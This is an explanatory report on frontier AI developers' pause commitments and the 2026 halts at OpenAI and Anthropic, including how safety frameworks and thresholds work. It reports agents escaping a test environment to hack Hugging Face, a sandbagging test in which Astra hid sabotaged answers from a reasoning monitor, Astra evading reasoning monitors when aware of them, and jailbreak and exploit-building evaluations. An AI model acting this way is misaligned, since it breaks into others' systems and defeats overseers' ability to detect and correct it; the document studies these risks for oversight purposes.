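# Pause commitments of frontier AI developers and what happens when several halt at once

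## What have frontier AI developers promised to halt?

A pause commitment is a published promise by an AI developer to hold back, restrict or stop work on a model if tests show dangerous abilities before adequate protections are ready. Most such promises come from frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each state their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their operators' control. These frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

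### If-then commitments

The frameworks share a few terms. An evaluation tests what a model can do or help a person do. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer is supposed to take stated action. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) from theft.

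*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form of an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are late, the developer delays deployment, development or both. A developer that finishes its safeguards in time therefore never has to halt.

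Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice. It may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development earlier, when warning signs appear.

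Nobody can test for such an ability directly. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, and compare their success at building a weapon with that of a group without the model. Researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins for a pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were simpler, such as sets of biology questions. A poor score on an easy test suggests that the model is far from the threshold, provided the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it.

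Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can both accept the promise. The doubters expect it to require little more than testing. But the promise depends on how precisely it defines X and Y, and the early definitions were loose. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described the companies' commitments as often vague and thinly justified. He still defended them as first versions that companies could try out and correct, arguing that mature risk management might take decades.

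### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models available at the time. Level 3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the deployment of new ones, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with their existing models in the meantime.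 In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they reach the market.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical risk, with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below with them. OpenAI could therefore still deploy a model with "high" hacking ability if safeguards lowered the risk to medium, and it noted that restricting access to trusted parties might be one such safeguard. The company described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary. Work that made a model safer could continue during a development halt. The chief executive would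 decide whether to pause, and the board could reverse that decision.

Google DeepMind published a framework in 2024 that gave the company more discretion. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model reached a warning level before the mitigations were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

The promise became international on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024): nine from the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Each agreed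 to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if the risk left after mitigation stayed below those thresholds. In the strongest sentence, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds.

That wording commits companies to a firm outcome but leaves most of the decisions leading to it up to them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its own model has crossed them. The commitments are voluntary, and a signatory may change its approach if it explains the change in public. No clause obliges one company to halt because another has. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle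 East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Four more companies joined later. The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but not all of them did. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework and six signatories without one: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

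The twelve companies did not all promise to halt the same thing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six are on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft promised to pause both if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon's promise covered only deployment. G42 said it would restrict deployment if its deployment safeguards were weak, and pause further development if its security was weak. xAI set numerical limits for deployment, including a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

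The texts have kept changing since that count, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) noted in its explanation of the rewrite that California, New York and the European Union had started to require developers to publish such frameworks. The published frameworks are still imprecise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment of AI companies, concluded that they had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

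### Training pauses, release holds and withdrawals

News reports use "pause" for several quite different acts. "Halt" serves here as the general word for three of them.

A training pause stops or postpones the training of a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The company wanted time to secure its research systems after its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked other firms, and after early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer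 products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A training pause does not by itself take anything away from users, and its effect on a developer's progress depends on how much of the work it covers.

A release hold keeps a finished model from general release or limits it to selected users. OpenAI placed a release hold on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." During a release hold, customers keep the older models, and the developer can keep training new ones. Its staff can also keep using the held model, including for research on its successor.

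Whether a promise not to "deploy" a model covers internal use depends on how the developer defines deployment. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined it as release for external impact, while Anthropic's policy of the same year also applied its deployment safeguards to use inside the company. The difference has grown more important as models have taken on more of the research, because a hold on public release alone does not stop a company from using a new model to build later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for that purpose.

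A withdrawal removes a model that customers already use. METR reproduced an example from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force from May 2025 until the 2026 rewrite. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic could supply neither those nor an adequate stopgap, the company would "de-deploy" it and substitute a less capable model until it could meet the standard. The developer would still have the withdrawn model's weights, unless it also deleted them, and could still train other models. Anthropic treated withdrawal as a remote possibility from the start. Under its 2023 policy, if a model already on sale proved more dangerous than tests had shown, the company would first stop supplying it to new customers and then try to add enough protection to keep serving existing ones. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot withdraw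 the model, because it cannot recall the copies.

A developer may combine these acts, for example by pausing a training run and holding back a finished model in the same week while continuing to sell all its existing products.

### Four ways for several developers to halt at once

When more than one developer has halted, the dates alone do not explain why.

Several frontier developers may halt at the same time by chance. They test for many of the same dangers, mainly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Rivals with models of similar ability may run into the same problem within weeks of each other, and each then acts on its own evidence and under its own policy.

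One developer may instead halt because another has. A rival's pause can reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, or lead customers and officials to ask why everyone else is carrying on. Without statements or documents from inside the company, outsiders can seldom tell whether the later developer would have halted anyway. A halt does not always lead others to halt. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, and neither had stopped work altogether.

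Developers can also halt by agreement, after settling between them what each will stop and on what terms. The Seoul signatories all made the same promise, but each made it about its own models and thresholds, so two of them could halt in the same week without having agreed anything with each other about that halt. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which frontier companies had signed by August 2026, is a shared call for a slower pace and does not commit them to stopping a particular training run on a particular day.

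Finally, a government may order developers to stop. Amodei has proposed a US law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous in mandatory tests, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported. A delay is still voluntary if the developer only informs the government of it. OpenAI told the US administration in August 2026 that it planned to delay Astra, and a White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

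Overlapping halts happen at about the same time, by chance or by imitation, but each developer decides separately. A joint halt takes place under a shared agreement or a rule that applies to all the developers concerned. If two companies hold back new models in the same month, each for its own reasons, the halts overlap, and either company can release its models without asking the other. The rest of the text relies on this distinction and on the one between training pauses, release holds and withdrawals, because they determine what has stopped and who may start it again.

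## How does an evaluation result lead to a halt?

After a dangerous test score, work on a model stops only if people at the developer judge what the score means, compare the model's safeguards with those their policy requires, and order a halt. Later they must decide that work can resume. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies who makes most of these decisions, and in August 2026 the company applied it to Astra, the first model it would place at the highest threshold.

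### Who decides at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the acceleration of AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which replaced the four risk levels of 2023. A model at the High threshold significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only at this level, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

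A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that a system's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the analysis of dangers behind such thresholds.

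Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since better methods may later reveal more capability. The advisory group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

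Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group judges from all the evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold. The results can depend heavily on how staff count refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the marks on three of four such biology tests, and the company treated it as High in that area as a precaution.

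A Safeguards Report then lists the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards. Version 2 dropped the 2023 method of scoring each model with and without safeguards, which OpenAI had come to regard as flawed. The company now assesses the safeguards one by one.

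The advisory group cannot halt a model on its own. As in 2023, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The framework has no separate procedure for restarting halted work, so presumably the same people decide when the safeguards are good enough.

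In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached Critical before the update. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, a plan Constantin (2026) described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

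By 18 November, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and added two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) keeps the advisory group and the board committee, but says only that the advisory group "may" review the decisions. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, so its treatment of Astra should be compared with version 2.

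### The finding on Astra

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra was that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It decided this on the night of 6 August 2026, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, but published no scores. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

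"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard of proof than "has reached". Version 2 allows the lower standard, because the extra safeguards during development also apply to a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. It also began to monitor every use in which Astra acted through tools, and could interrupt any of them. Axios reported that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

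Development of Astra did not stop altogether. On 18 August OpenAI reported that some training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how strictly one reads the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had written down a Critical standard. On a looser reading, the company met that condition by announcing stricter controls together with the finding, and only had to stop work that fell short of those controls. OpenAI acted in line with the looser reading. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement against the framework, which lists required security practices for High models but not for Critical ones.

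On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence came from automated tests and attacks directed by experts.

One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the later repair, and tries to build a working attack. It earns partial credit for up to 16 intermediate abilities, and full marks for a flaw if it runs code of its own choice in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The company cautioned that the score might be inflated because these old flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled.

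OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. This result is more relevant to the threshold than the perfect score is, because the Critical definition concerns finding new flaws, whereas ExploitBench gives the model the flaws.

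In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

However, the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the attacks that OpenAI described in most detail involved a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. No score determines how many systems count as "many". OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and chose the more cautious classification. Another company with the same results could have argued that its model was still High, and under the same rules it would not have had to halt.

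The opposite error, in which a model appears to be below a threshold it has reached, is harder to detect. It could happen if the model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sabotaged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The finding that Astra can break into protected systems still holds, because it did so, but any future finding that a similar model cannot do this would be less reliable.

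### What the threshold stopped and what the incident stopped

In July 2026, before OpenAI paused training, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI was still responding to the incident when it reached its finding on Astra, so several kinds of work were on hold at once for different reasons.

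| What stopped | Trigger | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra | Incident | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both | 28 August |
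| Internal Astra work that did not meet the stricter security controls | Threshold | As each workload met them |
| Public release of Astra | Mainly the threshold | 3 September, with limits on cyber use |

The division is not exact. OpenAI's August announcement cited both the incident and the Astra finding, but its account of 1 September linked the two-week pause to the incident alone. The order of events supports the later account. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security. The two-week pause is therefore poor evidence that a capability threshold can stop training, since a developer with an equally capable model and no such incident might never have paused.

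The threshold changed how OpenAI handled Astra from day to day. Automated monitors already covered reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for its strongest models, and after the finding the company extended them to every use of Astra with tools. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

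OpenAI gave only a general condition for restarting the largest run. It wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. Abdullahi noted in August, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, that the company had given no date for resuming. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after bringing new security and safety requirements into force, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Four days after the restart, it publicly classified Astra as Critical. The restart was consistent with the framework only if OpenAI had by then specified an adequate Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

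### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to address the risk that a malicious user would direct Astra to cause severe harm, and the risk that Astra would cause such harm through actions nobody had authorised. Its argument for release relied on different tests for each risk.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. According to the system card, OpenAI generates the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests using attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains why an older model scores low. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training, so the result is more informative about unfamiliar attacks. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, which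 is a large share if attackers can try many times. To protect against malicious users, OpenAI also relied on classifiers that screen requests, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and limits on who could use the strongest cyber abilities.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems and recorded whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's rejection of one of its actions. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

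OpenAI released the model on 3 September. A version of its internal monitoring, which can stop a task, also applies to outside users. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work. It first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders later.

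OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the release, also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning missed more of the attacks when Astra was told about the monitor. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The institute ran out of time to test the model on longer tasks with tools and made no claim about how well monitors would work overall.

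On 9 September OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. The evidence supports the claim that Astra was better behaved and better guarded than the model it replaced. OpenAI's leadership had to decide whether these improvements "sufficiently minimized" the risk from a model much better at hacking, and the framework sets no numerical threshold for that phrase.

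### A threshold without a halt

Anthropic's assessment against its threshold for AI-accelerated research had a different result. In March 2025 the company had split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling out that level was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

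Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, and in April it clarified the definition of dramatic acceleration. To meet the definition, AI would have to double the rate of progress in overall AI capability, so that one year brought as much progress as two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since researchers can work faster without the models improving at the same rate.

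On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, which covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The crossing did not require a halt. Axios reported that the February rewrite had rolled back Anthropic's original promise to pause training. The new policy relies mainly on publication. Anthropic issues Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic said in April that it could still pause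 development even where the policy did not require it.

Requiring a company to publish its reasoning restrains it only if the reasoning is good, and outside reviewers had already found fault with Anthropic's. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied in part on a staff survey, but METR judged that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

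METR then examined the acceleration itself. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, five days before the company's filing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

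The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and found that people still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

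METR also gave reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

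Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

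Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central figures are that the rate of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its former level, slightly short of a doubling. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap, and METR's comparison period is not the one in Anthropic's definition. Because Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress, the company could declare it crossed without settling whether AI had already doubled the rate.

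### Why similar models can trigger at different times

OpenAI also has thresholds for AI research, but they differ from Anthropic's. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it outperforms human research scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra below even the High threshold. Two months later Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold, which requires a doubling of pace, whereas the speed criterion for OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold increase.

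The same model could have crossed Anthropic's threshold long before it reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Only OpenAI's threshold comes with an instruction to stop development, so Anthropic would not necessarily have halted first, and the date a company declares a crossing is a poor guide to when it will halt.

The result also depends on which tests are used and which models are assessed. OpenAI retired two older hacking evaluations before judging Astra because its models were scoring close to the maximum. A developer that kept using those evaluations would have had trouble telling a High model from a Critical one. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure, partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An assessment limited to public models would have detected the same trend later.

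Companies also differ in how sure they want to be before they act. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold, 25 days before announcing that it did. A rival that waited for confirmation would have left its model under the old controls for most of August.

Two developers that reach the same threshold on the same day, with the same evidence, may not both have to halt. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, it released the model because it considered the safeguards sufficient. With Astra, a single company kept running workloads that already met the new security controls in August, while other workloads using the same model had to wait.

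## How do rivals' actions change what each developer has promised?

Whether a developer must halt can depend on its rivals as well as its own test results. Some frameworks contain competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises whose force depends on what rival developers do or are able to do. Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if its close rivals are all demonstrably careful and it falls short of their standard. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has made some of its protocols depend on whether the rest of the industry adopts them.

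### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was almost independent of its rivals. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

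Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise. It now lists the safety measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks the industry-wide measures would keep catastrophic risk low, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

The two lists are nearly the same for the least demanding threshold, which concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against this, and expects but does not guarantee that it will also meet the industry recommendation.

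The lists differ at the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The industry recommendation is much harder to meet. A developer should make a strong argument that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. The developer should also be able to stop its own insiders, including its chief executive, from misusing the models. The February rewrite therefore matters most for the most capable models, where the original promise would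 have been hardest to keep.

Even the recommended level of security depends partly on rivals. Anthropic would base it on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, so the standard would be easier to meet if more developers joined.

### When Anthropic must delay

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes three scenarios in which rivals' behaviour or abilities create a duty for Anthropic. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, appears to be the newest text as of early December 2026. It words the three scenarios the same way as the February text.

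The first two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

The second route still requires a doubled rate of progress, but Anthropic revised the details in July. It must now be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. The observed baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In the company's example, which uses round numbers, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3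 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. The threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays the same.

Anthropic calls the first scenario "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if the company has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. Of its current commitments, this is the closest to the original promise to pause. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is a lower standard of proof than the clear evidence needed for the duty to begin.

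The second scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", requires strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk from its models is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its own highly capable models until it does. The duty to delay would presumably also end if a new competitor appeared that could not make such an argument, because the scenario would no longer apply.

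The third scenario, "General upleveling", covers individual safeguards and is not limited to highly capable models. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has introduced a measure that reduces one of the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could introduce the same measure at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to reach that standard, but it does not necessarily have to delay anything. The policy sets no end point for this duty.

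Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The words "soon" and "significant lead" have no numerical definition, and outsiders can see little of a rival's unreleased models and internal safeguards.

The scenarios also leave a gap where competition is likely to be fiercest. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are close to a highly capable model. One rival can show that its risks are contained, and the other publishes almost nothing. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead. The second does not apply because the evidence does not cover all competitors, and one secretive developer anywhere in the world is enough to cause that. Anthropic might have to copy a particular safeguard from the careful rival, but nothing in Appendix A would oblige it to wait.

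This case is no longer distant, since Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold. It is less clear whether any particular model is now highly capable, because the definition applies to a model, while acceleration describes the company's work as a whole. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote in an updated stock market filing that it had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold. But the first scenario also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, so whether the company must delay depends largely on how close its rivals are. OpenAI placed Astra below its own threshold in September, but that threshold differs from Anthropic's, so the placement does not settle how close OpenAI is.

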